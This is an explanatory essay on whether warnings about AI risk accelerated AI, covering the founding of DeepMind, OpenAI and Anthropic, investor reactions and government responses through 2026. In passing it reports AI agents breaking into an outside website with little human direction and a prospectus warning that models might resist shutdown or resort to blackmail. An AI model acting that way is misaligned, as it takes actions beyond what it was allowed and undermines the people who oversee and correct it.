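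The idea of a rival laboratory was older than the quarrel that many accounts of OpenAI start with. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit and pay its researchers as a start-up might. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both reproduce it.

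Unlike Karnofsky's friend, who rushed off before hearing the argument about haste, Altman first asked the cautious question of whether anyone could prevent AI. He decided that no one could, and then turned to who should build it. To prevent this reaction, people would have to convince their listeners that slowing down is possible, which is a separate claim from saying that AI is dangerous and often a harder one to support.

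A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they announced OpenAI that December. Concern about danger affected their plans for OpenAI as well as their decision to found it. In November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

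Much of Musk's fear was of AI in the hands of one rival, DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two of OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports a 2017 email in which they raised the same worry about Musk, telling him that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left in February 2018. A warning about AI in general had become a series of warnings about whoever was ahead, which are much easier to address by starting another company.

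OpenAI's early money also came partly from people who took the risk seriously. In 2017 Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30m and received a seat on its board for several years. The foundation mainly wanted influence over a company it expected to be important, rather than to help it grow. Karnofsky has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but that he does not accept that OpenAI has been a force for harm. He also said the grant gave his foundation a part in the company's early decisions. His position is odd, given that he later described the friend who runs off to build AI, but it suggests that somebody can understand the whole argument about haste and still fund a frontier developer.

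The grant's effect on the speed of AI progress is uncertain. Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019, more than thirty times as much, but OpenAI could not have known in 2017 that this was coming. The grant may also have reassured researchers who cared about safety that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. If so, the people who joined probably did more to advance AI than the money did.

### The company that left OpenAI

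Dario Amodei led the work at OpenAI that produced GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major risk. According to Metz and colleagues, Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers tried to persuade the board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. In 2021, about 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls.

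Anthropic announced its first funding round, led by Tallinn, in May 2021. It raised $124m. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. At least two of the investors had spent years giving money to reduce the risks of AI, so they almost certainly knew the argument about haste. They apparently thought it was better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

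This is the clearest case in the record of concern about AI funding its development. But it doesn't fit Karnofsky's story well, because the investors acted on the entire warning. Clearer communication probably wouldn't have stopped them, and might have led them to invest more. Two years later, Amazon and Google together invested $6bn, nearly fifty times the first round, and neither needed to share the founders' worries to see the value of what the founders had made.

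### Early money and large money

The table sets the main payments of the period side by side, with the motive that the record best supports.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel's firm invests in DeepMind | $2.25m | Promise of AGI and taste for a contrarian bet |
| 2012 | Google hires Geoffrey Hinton and two students | $44m | Their results in image recognition |
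| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | about $650m | Progress shown on Atari games |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI | $30m | Concern about risk, with a board seat |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | $1bn | Commercial use of AI in its cloud business |
| 2021 | Tallinn and others fund Anthropic | $124m | Concern about risk, at least for the largest safety donors |

People chiefly concerned about risk paid $154m, or about 8% of the total. This figure is rough, partly because it treats a purchase price as a research budget. It leaves out whatever Musk gave to DeepMind and OpenAI, which would raise the share. It also leaves out what Google spent on DeepMind after the sale, which Mallaby puts at nearly a billion dollars a year and which would lower the share a great deal.

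A dollar in 2010 may have mattered far more than one in 2019, so the dollar totals, which suggest that worried people mattered little, may understate their influence. Mallaby says that Hassabis gave up half his company for Thiel's money because he had no other backer, with a working product still more than ten years away. The price supports this account, since a founder with two interested investors would probably have got better terms.

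### Would the race have happened anyway?

People who blame safety advocates for the race can tell the history as a single chain of events. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and DeepMind got started. Hassabis alarmed Musk, who invested. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk further, and he helped to found OpenAI. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft alarmed Amodei, who left to found Anthropic. On this account, the later companies would not have existed, or not in the same form, without the first introduction. Altman's memories also support this account. According to Fortune (2025), he has said that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that pursuing AGI was "cancelable" at the time.

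The reply is that the technology was about to attract a great deal of money from people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. In the autumn of 2012, Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three $12m to join it. Hinton instead held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44m, while the bids were still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google.

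The auction is the best piece of evidence against the simple chain. The bidders wanted people who could make neural networks work, and there is no sign that a warning about superintelligence had influenced any of the three large companies. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he decided to sell once he saw from the auction what large companies would pay for talent. Computing was getting cheaper, and Google had its own research group, Google Brain, whose researchers helped to develop the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on. According to *Book review*, even Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but the first fits the auction well.

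The two sides mostly agree about these events but disagree about how soon others would have made the same progress. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that DeepMind would have had a 50% chance of finding another backer without Yudkowsky's introduction. If losing DeepMind would have delayed AGI by two years, the introduction brought AGI forward by one year on average. If other companies would have limited that delay to three months, it brought AGI forward by about six weeks on average. The auction makes the shorter delay more plausible for neural networks in general, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, since a company can pay a great deal for image recognition without wanting to build AGI.

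The best case for a large counterfactual effect is probably the later decision to build ever larger language models. OpenAI made that bet early. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much it could gain by scaling up models, and fell behind for a while. As late as 2022, Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models could work, and that he would stay sceptical until one could pass something like an advanced biology exam. Five months later, OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which answered 59 of 60 questions correctly. His doubts suggest that it was not obvious to everyone with money that these models were worth building. People who believed in AGI, many of them because they feared it, went ahead years before the rest of the industry was convinced.

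OpenAI's founding did not immediately start a race, however. Mallaby describes DeepMind as "super chill" in 2016. It had tried hard to stop Sutskever from leaving Google for OpenAI, but it was well ahead and remained unworried until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Then Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war", and Google merged its two AI laboratories. OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, but it seems to have had little effect on DeepMind's pace for most of its first seven years, until ChatGPT became popular.

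Altman's conduct also fits poorly with his belief that nobody could stop AI. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the lawsuit, he said he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He wrote that one advantage was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Discouraging one rival is far from stopping AI, but if a single release could put investors off new companies, the number of companies in the race was not fixed, and founding another was a real choice.

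### Are worried founders better than the alternative?

Even if worried people sped AI up, they might have made it safer. In response to the charge that Hassabis is a hypocrite for building something he calls dangerous, Mallaby argues that matters would be no better if Hassabis quit to become a professor of theoretical physics, so staying involved may be a legitimate choice. Suleyman has said he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the harms of AI, not to stop it.

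Some evidence suggests that the founders' worries changed what they did. When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions, so they gave up the extra money and sold to Google. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety work on AGI, and he made a point of talking to job applicants about the risks.

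Such arrangements have a poor record of lasting. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015. Hassabis later tried at length to take DeepMind out of Google, but failed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit company under it and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. When its board removed Altman in 2023 because members no longer trusted him, investors and employees forced it to back down within five days. In each case the founders designed a safeguard while they had little money, and it then had to withstand pressure from the people who supplied much more.

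Mallaby draws a similar lesson from a recent dispute between Amodei and the Pentagon. Amodei would not let the American military use Anthropic's systems for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Mallaby thinks the head of one laboratory can do little to make AI safe, because a few careful companies don't help much if the others are careless. He thinks governments must impose standards on all of them. If that is right, whether a company's founders worry about AI risk matters less than either side of the debate supposes.

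Worried founders may also add competitors that profit-seekers would not. Someone who wants only profit has little reason to start a company if a stronger one already exists, and may buy its shares instead, but someone who thinks the stronger company will ruin the world has a reason to compete with it even at a loss. Musk did this after Google bought DeepMind, and Amodei did something similar when he left OpenAI. Each could reasonably say that his company would be more careful, but each also added another frontier developer. Still, a single developer with no rivals might have been worse, especially if Musk was right about Google.

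### Evidence that could separate the two views

Historians could test the first link by finding out whom else DeepMind approached in 2010. Mallaby's claim that there was no alternative comes from a biography based largely on interviews, and founders may remember having fewer options than they did. Yudkowsky's introduction would seem much less important if an email showed that a second investor was about to say yes, and more important if records showed many rejections.

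Google's internal documents would probably be the most useful evidence on the later links. If Google's researchers already had a large language model ready and a release date set before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI brought the public race forward by months at most. If Google's managers had decided not to release such models, OpenAI could have brought it forward by several years. It would also help to know what Sutskever and Amodei's colleagues would have worked on if OpenAI had never hired them. Scientists who would have trained similar models elsewhere did little to speed up progress by joining OpenAI.

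Progress in laboratories that had little contact with safety advocates is an informative comparison only for the years before GPT-3, when nobody had yet shown that the approach would work. Baidu's 2012 bid for Hinton falls in that period. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a very strong model in early 2025, but by then OpenAI's success was widely known. DeepSeek's model therefore shows that others could follow quickly, but not that they would have led.

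Good intentions and founding documents are already on the record, but they don't show whether worried founders made AI safer. That requires evidence of whether the founders later made substantial sacrifices for safety. In DeepMind's case, we would need to find out whether Google ever turned down military work because of the condition DeepMind's founders had set.

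## How do investors respond today to claims that AI is powerful and dangerous?

Investors keep funding companies that call their own products dangerous, but they seem to be paying for revenue and expected growth rather than for the danger. In September 2026, investors sold AI shares when the heads of several developers issued a warning and called for a slowdown. We can't cleanly separate the effect of a warning from the effects of products, sales and borrowing costs in any of these cases, though the timing makes some explanations much less likely.

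### An essay that became a hedge fund

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had researched AI safety there. A few weeks later he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay predicting that AI would soon need enormous amounts of chips, electricity and data centres. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control machines much smarter than people, and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. By the end of the year he had started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225m, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), a German profile of the fund. The fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

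The essay probably brought in this first money. Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had worked as a researcher, so his investors had little else to judge him by. They were backing his claims about AI's growth, since the fund invested in companies that would profit from a boom in chips and data centres.

The essay accounts for much less of the fund's later growth. The fund gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, which would have turned $225m into about $3.6bn. By early July it reportedly held about $45bn, including borrowed money and stakes in private companies. Most of the difference must have come from borrowing and from later investors, who had seen his returns as well as his essay.

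The borrowing nearly ruined him, because the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital, so a 17% fall in the shares was enough to wipe out two-thirds of the capital. When shares in AI hardware companies fell in July, the banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that around $10bn was left, mostly in private companies. In a regulatory filing for the end of September, the fund listed about $533m of shares, plus options on shares worth about $1bn.

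These figures overstate how much the fund did to speed up AI. When it buys a listed share, the money goes to whoever sold the share, not to the company. The purchase can help the company indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise new capital, but holding $45bn of shares provides far less than $45bn in funding for AI capabilities.

### A model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software first. Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* (2026) collects the claims and the first reactions, which ranged from alarm to ridicule.

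Several critics called the announcement marketing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, questioned whether Anthropic had designed it to attract investment without much scrutiny, according to *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, a hostile article in the newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond. The article's own case rests largely on timing: Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, customers were complaining about its coding assistant, and the assistant's source code had just leaked. This timing is weak evidence, because companies preparing to sell shares usually have some bad news they would rather not draw attention to.

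The technical objections are better, and *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, describes several. Anthropic's model succeeded in 72.4% of attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser, but the rate fell to about 4% without the two flaws most favourable to it, as Anthropic itself had disclosed. Anthropic also spoke of thousands of serious flaws, but people had reviewed only about 198 of the findings. A security firm, AISLE, reproduced one of the discoveries with eight openly available models, some tiny, though it may be easier to recognise a flaw that has already been found.

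These objections suggest that Anthropic exaggerated the danger rather than invented it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, replied that Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many bugs and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security companies, and that a false claim would quickly have backfired. The companies' cooperation is probably the best evidence, because they could check the flaws in their own software.

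At first, Anthropic's valuation seems to strongly support the marketing theory. The company was valued at about $380bn when it announced Mythos, which it said was too dangerous to sell. Weeks later, in May, investors valued it at $900bn, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

But revenue was growing just as fast. Anthropic took in $4.58bn in 2025 and $16.29bn in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn, 47% more than in the second quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $11.5bn in the second quarter and $4.8bn in the first. The first quarter, which ended a week before the announcement, therefore brought in more than all of 2025.

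| Valuation | Revenue of the nearest quarter, times four | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| About $380bn, before Mythos | $19bn | 20.0 |
| $900bn, May 2026 | $46bn | 19.5 |
| $1.5tn, November 2026 | $68bn | 22.1 |

Investors therefore paid about the same for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue before and after the announcement. The comparison is rough because an investor in May could not yet see the whole quarter's sales, and the November valuation includes shares that employees may receive later (without them it was about $1.1tn). But a large premium for danger should have shown up in the last column.

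Mythos might still have raised revenue by making Anthropic famous, which could explain some of the second quarter's growth but none of the growth before April. Khaleej Times attributes the growth to demand for Anthropic's models, especially its coding assistant. The company's valuation had also tripled during 2025, from $61.5bn to $183bn, while its annualised revenue grew fivefold, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different theory of why safety and sales went together. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him saying in late 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand, and if he is right, customers were paying for reassurance.

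### The Monday after Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons included AI's growing ability to improve itself and a recent incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents broke into an outside website with little human direction. Altman and Musk agreed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) in 2026.

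AI shares fell around the world on the Monday. An index of chip makers dropped 6% and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 1.7% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%. But shares in software companies such as Adobe and Workday rose, according to IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*.

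The split between chip and software stocks is more informative than the size of the fall. Investors seem to have reacted to the proposed slowdown, concluding that AI companies might need fewer chips and that older software firms would have longer before AI competed with them. If they had read the essay as an advertisement for AI's power, they should have bought chip makers, and if they had read it mainly as a forecast of disaster, they had no reason to buy software companies. It is unclear whether they reacted to the danger at all.

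Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement they would have expected without it. If chip shares normally move twice as far as the Nasdaq 100, a 1.7% fall in the index would predict a 3.4% fall in chip shares, and the remaining 2.6 points of their fall would be attributed to the news. The method works less well when several pieces of news arrive together. That weekend investors learned of the essay, Altman's support for it and the cancelled IPO, and they were already worried about rising borrowing costs and the industry's debts. Studying a warning that came with no promise to slow down, such as the Mythos announcement, would better isolate the effect of claims about danger.

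Some investors didn't believe the warnings. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, called them "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Anthropic's growth had slowed, from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% in three months is still fast enough that few companies would feel a need to excuse it. Deutsche Bank took the warnings more seriously but doubted that companies would slow down while their rivals continued. If many investors agreed with the bank, a credible slowdown would have made share prices fall further than they did.

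Aschenbrenner treated one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down as a reason to invest. In a letter to his investors dated 24 November, he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself, and cited this to explain why he remained so confident. The two men roughly agreed about what was happening. Whether investors respond to the same news by investing more or less may depend on whether they expect anyone to act on the danger.

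### Raising money during a pause

In late September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Days later it was seeking at least $30bn from investors at a valuation of about $1.4tn, up from $852bn in March, according to *OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, by Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary for Bloomberg. In the same week OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its internal safety standards. One person told the reporters that investors were leading the demand for the funding deal.

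The reporting suggests that OpenAI's fundraising had ordinary financial explanations, rather than investors rewarding the company for having something too dangerous to release. OpenAI needed to replace the money it would have raised in its IPO, and it had already been considering a round at $1.2tn. Its annualised revenue had also grown by 70% since July, according to one source. Concern about safety affected the fundraising mainly because Altman gave it as his reason for postponing the IPO. He said he wanted to adjust to a new level of AI capability without the pressure of running a newly public company.

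The investors' enthusiasm didn't last. By 6 November OpenAI had received only $11bn, at a valuation of $1.25tn, and had cut its target to between $15bn and $20bn, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The total soon reached $15bn (Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*). AI shares had fallen heavily in October. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) lists worries behind the fall, including Amodei's and Altman's comments in September, the industry's debts, possible obstacles to new data centres after the US midterm elections, and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

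The warnings may have cost OpenAI money, but they were only one of several causes. The company still raised $15bn at a valuation 47% higher than in March, so some investors were willing to invest despite a withheld model and a pause in training. These figures don't show whether OpenAI would have raised more without them.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic published its prospectus for an IPO in October 2026, and used 93 of the 335 pages to describe risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News'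 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The number of pages on risk proves little, because companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats the control of AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. If Anthropic believed that fear attracted investors, it missed an obvious opportunity to use that fear. However, executives are legally responsible for what they put in a prospectus, so they may have been more careful there than they would be in an essay.

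Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which were priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The IPO raised $81.3bn, the most on record, and Anthropic sold another $26bn of shares privately. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against a wider purpose. The price above the range suggests that any such discount was small. But some investors had earlier expected a valuation of roughly $2tn rather than $1.5tn, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

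The share price then moved so much that it would have hidden any modest effect of the risk disclosures. It reached $115.10 on the first day, 19 November, and fell to $73.85 six days later, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

It is also unclear how much the new money will speed up AI. Anthropic already had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it didn't need the IPO to pay for its next model. But it has also promised to spend roughly $900bn on computing over the coming decades, more than its savings can cover, so the money raised in November may matter more for AI in 2029 than in 2027.

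### Does talk of catastrophe advertise the product?

The complaint about Mythos is a version of an older, more general one. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and presents them as a threat instead of a promise. Vinsel was writing mostly about academics and other critics, but people now make a similar complaint about AI companies, because a company that warns its technology is dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful.

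Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a different accusation in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that companies find distant catastrophes convenient because these don't threaten today's profits. If AI remains controllable, the companies lose nothing, and if it doesn't, profits stop mattering. Meanwhile, the companies can look responsible by funding safety research and avoid accountability for the harm they are already doing. This would be a reason to distrust their warnings whether or not the warnings excite investors.

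Loi and colleagues are right that extinction barely enters an investor's calculations. thezvi points out that AI might kill everyone, but that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that outcome. But Loi and colleagues' argument dates from 2025 and fits 2026 less well. By then AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI had put off its IPO, and the call for a slowdown had lost shareholders money within a day.

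Some people who warn about AI are not trying to sell anything. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct, according to The State of AI. He put the probability above 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. He said this about three weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its prospectus, which suggests he was not trying to please investors.

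The companies that have made the most money from AI also tend to avoid the subject. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that the technology had never worried him. If fear sold chips, he had more reason than almost anybody to spread it. This isn't decisive, because Nvidia sells to nearly every developer and doesn't need to convince investors that one model is unlike all the others, whereas a start-up with no revenue might need to. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and sounded much more cheerful by 2024, when the company was extremely valuable. He may have used fear while it was useful. He may also have come under pressure from investors and lawyers, in which case they evidently didn't think talk of extinction was good for business.

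A warning can be accurate even if whoever gives it profits from it. A locksmith profits when people hear about burglaries, but the burglaries can still be real. An investor has to examine the software to find out whether Mythos could break into it, and Anthropic's motives are of limited help.

### Telling a costly warning from a cheap one

An investor learns little from a warning that a company would have given whether or not it was true. A warning is more informative if giving it would have hurt a company that didn't believe it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer could earn $3bn by releasing a model, or gain publicity worth $1bn by withholding it and calling it too dangerous to release. If the model is harmless, withholding it leaves the developer $2bn worse off. The developer would therefore withhold the model only if it expected a release to cause more than $2bn of damage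 to its business.

Now suppose the developer is short of computers and could have earned only $500m from the release. It then makes a profit of $500m by withholding the model, even if it invented the danger. The announcement is the same in both cases, so the investor has to find out how much the developer gave up by withholding the model.

It is hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos. A hostile newsletter cites an OpenAI memo that describes Anthropic as short of computing power. A shortage would have meant that Anthropic gave up little, but OpenAI is a rival and has its own reasons for claiming one. Anthropic did promise to publish a report by 6 July on the flaws that its partners had found and fixed. Setting a date makes bluffing riskier, because everyone knows when to check.

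Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI a lot of money if the model was much better than the one already on sale, but little if it was a disappointment. The company kept competing, launching a new AI agent and a $500-a-month subscription the same week. Postponing the IPO seems to have cost more, since OpenAI had to raise money privately and got about half of what it wanted. An essay costs almost nothing to write, although Amodei's may have reduced what investors would pay for his company two months before it sold shares. A risk section in a prospectus is probably the cheapest warning, since leaving it out would be more dangerous for the company than including it.

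Unfortunately, a costly warning is also better evidence that a model is powerful. An investor who sees a company give up billions of dollars rather than release a model has equally good reason to think that the model is dangerous and that it can do remarkable things. Whether he then invests probably depends on how long he expects the company to hold the model back. If the company will sell a safer version in six months, he has learned about a valuable product before it reaches the market. But if the company and its rivals really intend to slow down for years, the revenue he was counting on will arrive late, as the owners of chip shares seem to have concluded that Monday in September.

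## Do governments respond to warnings by regulating or by racing?

Governments have responded to warnings about AI by both regulating and racing, but usually with steps milder than a law or a crash programme, such as setting up institutes, signing voluntary agreements and proposing large budgets. Only some have passed binding rules. The officials keenest to race generally had reasons to do so before anyone warned them. The effect of a warning seems to depend on whether an official concludes only that AI matters, or also that nobody can yet control it.

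### Nine forums and a $32bn proposal

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". They invited technology executives, civil rights leaders and researchers. The eighth forum dealt with doomsday scenarios and the ninth, on the same day, with national security. The senators also heard private briefings, including the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

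The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024. They wanted the government to spend at least $32bn a year on AI outside defence, and they hoped to reach that level quickly through "emergency" funding like the funding Schumer helped arrange for semiconductors in 2022, as AIP's *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* explains. They were much vaguer about regulation, and The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* describes the document as light on calls for specific rules.

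The Senate AI Working Group took the $32bn figure from a 2021 proposal by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired. The senators' request looks like the reaction Karnofsky feared, since they made it after months of hearing about AI's risks. But the forums can't explain a figure that predates them, although they may have given the three-year-old proposal more powerful sponsors. Schumer also didn't sound much like someone reacting to danger. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024), he said that "no technology offers more promise to our modern world" before turning to the "policy challenges".

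The roadmap also did not provide any money itself, and the Congress that received it passed very little legislation. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, calls the session historically slow and unproductive. He blames this for the failure of three bills that his group had helped edit to make AI safer. The same inertia would have made an emergency spending bill hard to pass.

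The White House could act faster than Congress, but its action didn't last. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Green-Lowe cites this as a reason to lobby Congress, which seldom repeals its own laws.

### How Britain turned AI money into a safety institute

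In Britain, a warning redirected government money towards safety. In April 2023 the government announced £100m for a taskforce on large AI models. The taskforce's main aims at the time were to help Britain build and adopt such models and to give the country its own capabilities.

A month later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also met that month. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety. The taskforce turned to studying the risks of the most capable models, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests them.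 (It is now called the AI Security Institute.)

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not promise to limit its development.

The £100m predated the statement on extinction, so the warning seems to have changed the money's purpose more than its amount. This is roughly the opposite of what happened to the investor in the earlier example. But the shift was only partial. On the first day of the summit, the government tripled its budget for AI research computers to £300m, and researchers can use such machines to build better models as well as to test them for dangerous behaviour. Sunak may also have wanted Britain to have a prominent role in a new industry, and hosting a summit on AI safety would have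 served that aim whether or not he was frightened.

British ministers have been slower to legislate. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024 had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models. When more than 100 parliamentarians pressed for it, ministers replied that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

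### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security, made the most explicit official call for a race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

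The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military purchasing, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. They described AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", but the recommendation included no measure for keeping such a system under control.

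It is unclear whether any warning about AI influenced the commissioners. Aschenbrenner's essay had circulated widely in the months before, and some people who worry about AI blamed it, and by extension themselves, for the recommendation. If the commissioners were following him, they took up his call to stay ahead of China and left out his warning about control. But they may have reached their position without him. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Someone can conclude that from the history of technology without reading anything about AI risk.

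Critics noticed that the report referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed. This small mistake suggests that the commissioners had not looked closely at the technology they wanted the country to race for. The commission can only advise Congress, so its proposal shows what 12 commissioners wanted and isn't evidence that the government adopted a crash programme.

### September 2026

Amodei's call for slower progress on 12 September 2026 was a stronger test of how governments respond, because he ran one of the leading AI companies and was asking for something that would cost it money. He wanted both governments and companies to cooperate on the pace of AI. Within two days, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September, Trump said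 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Three days later Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

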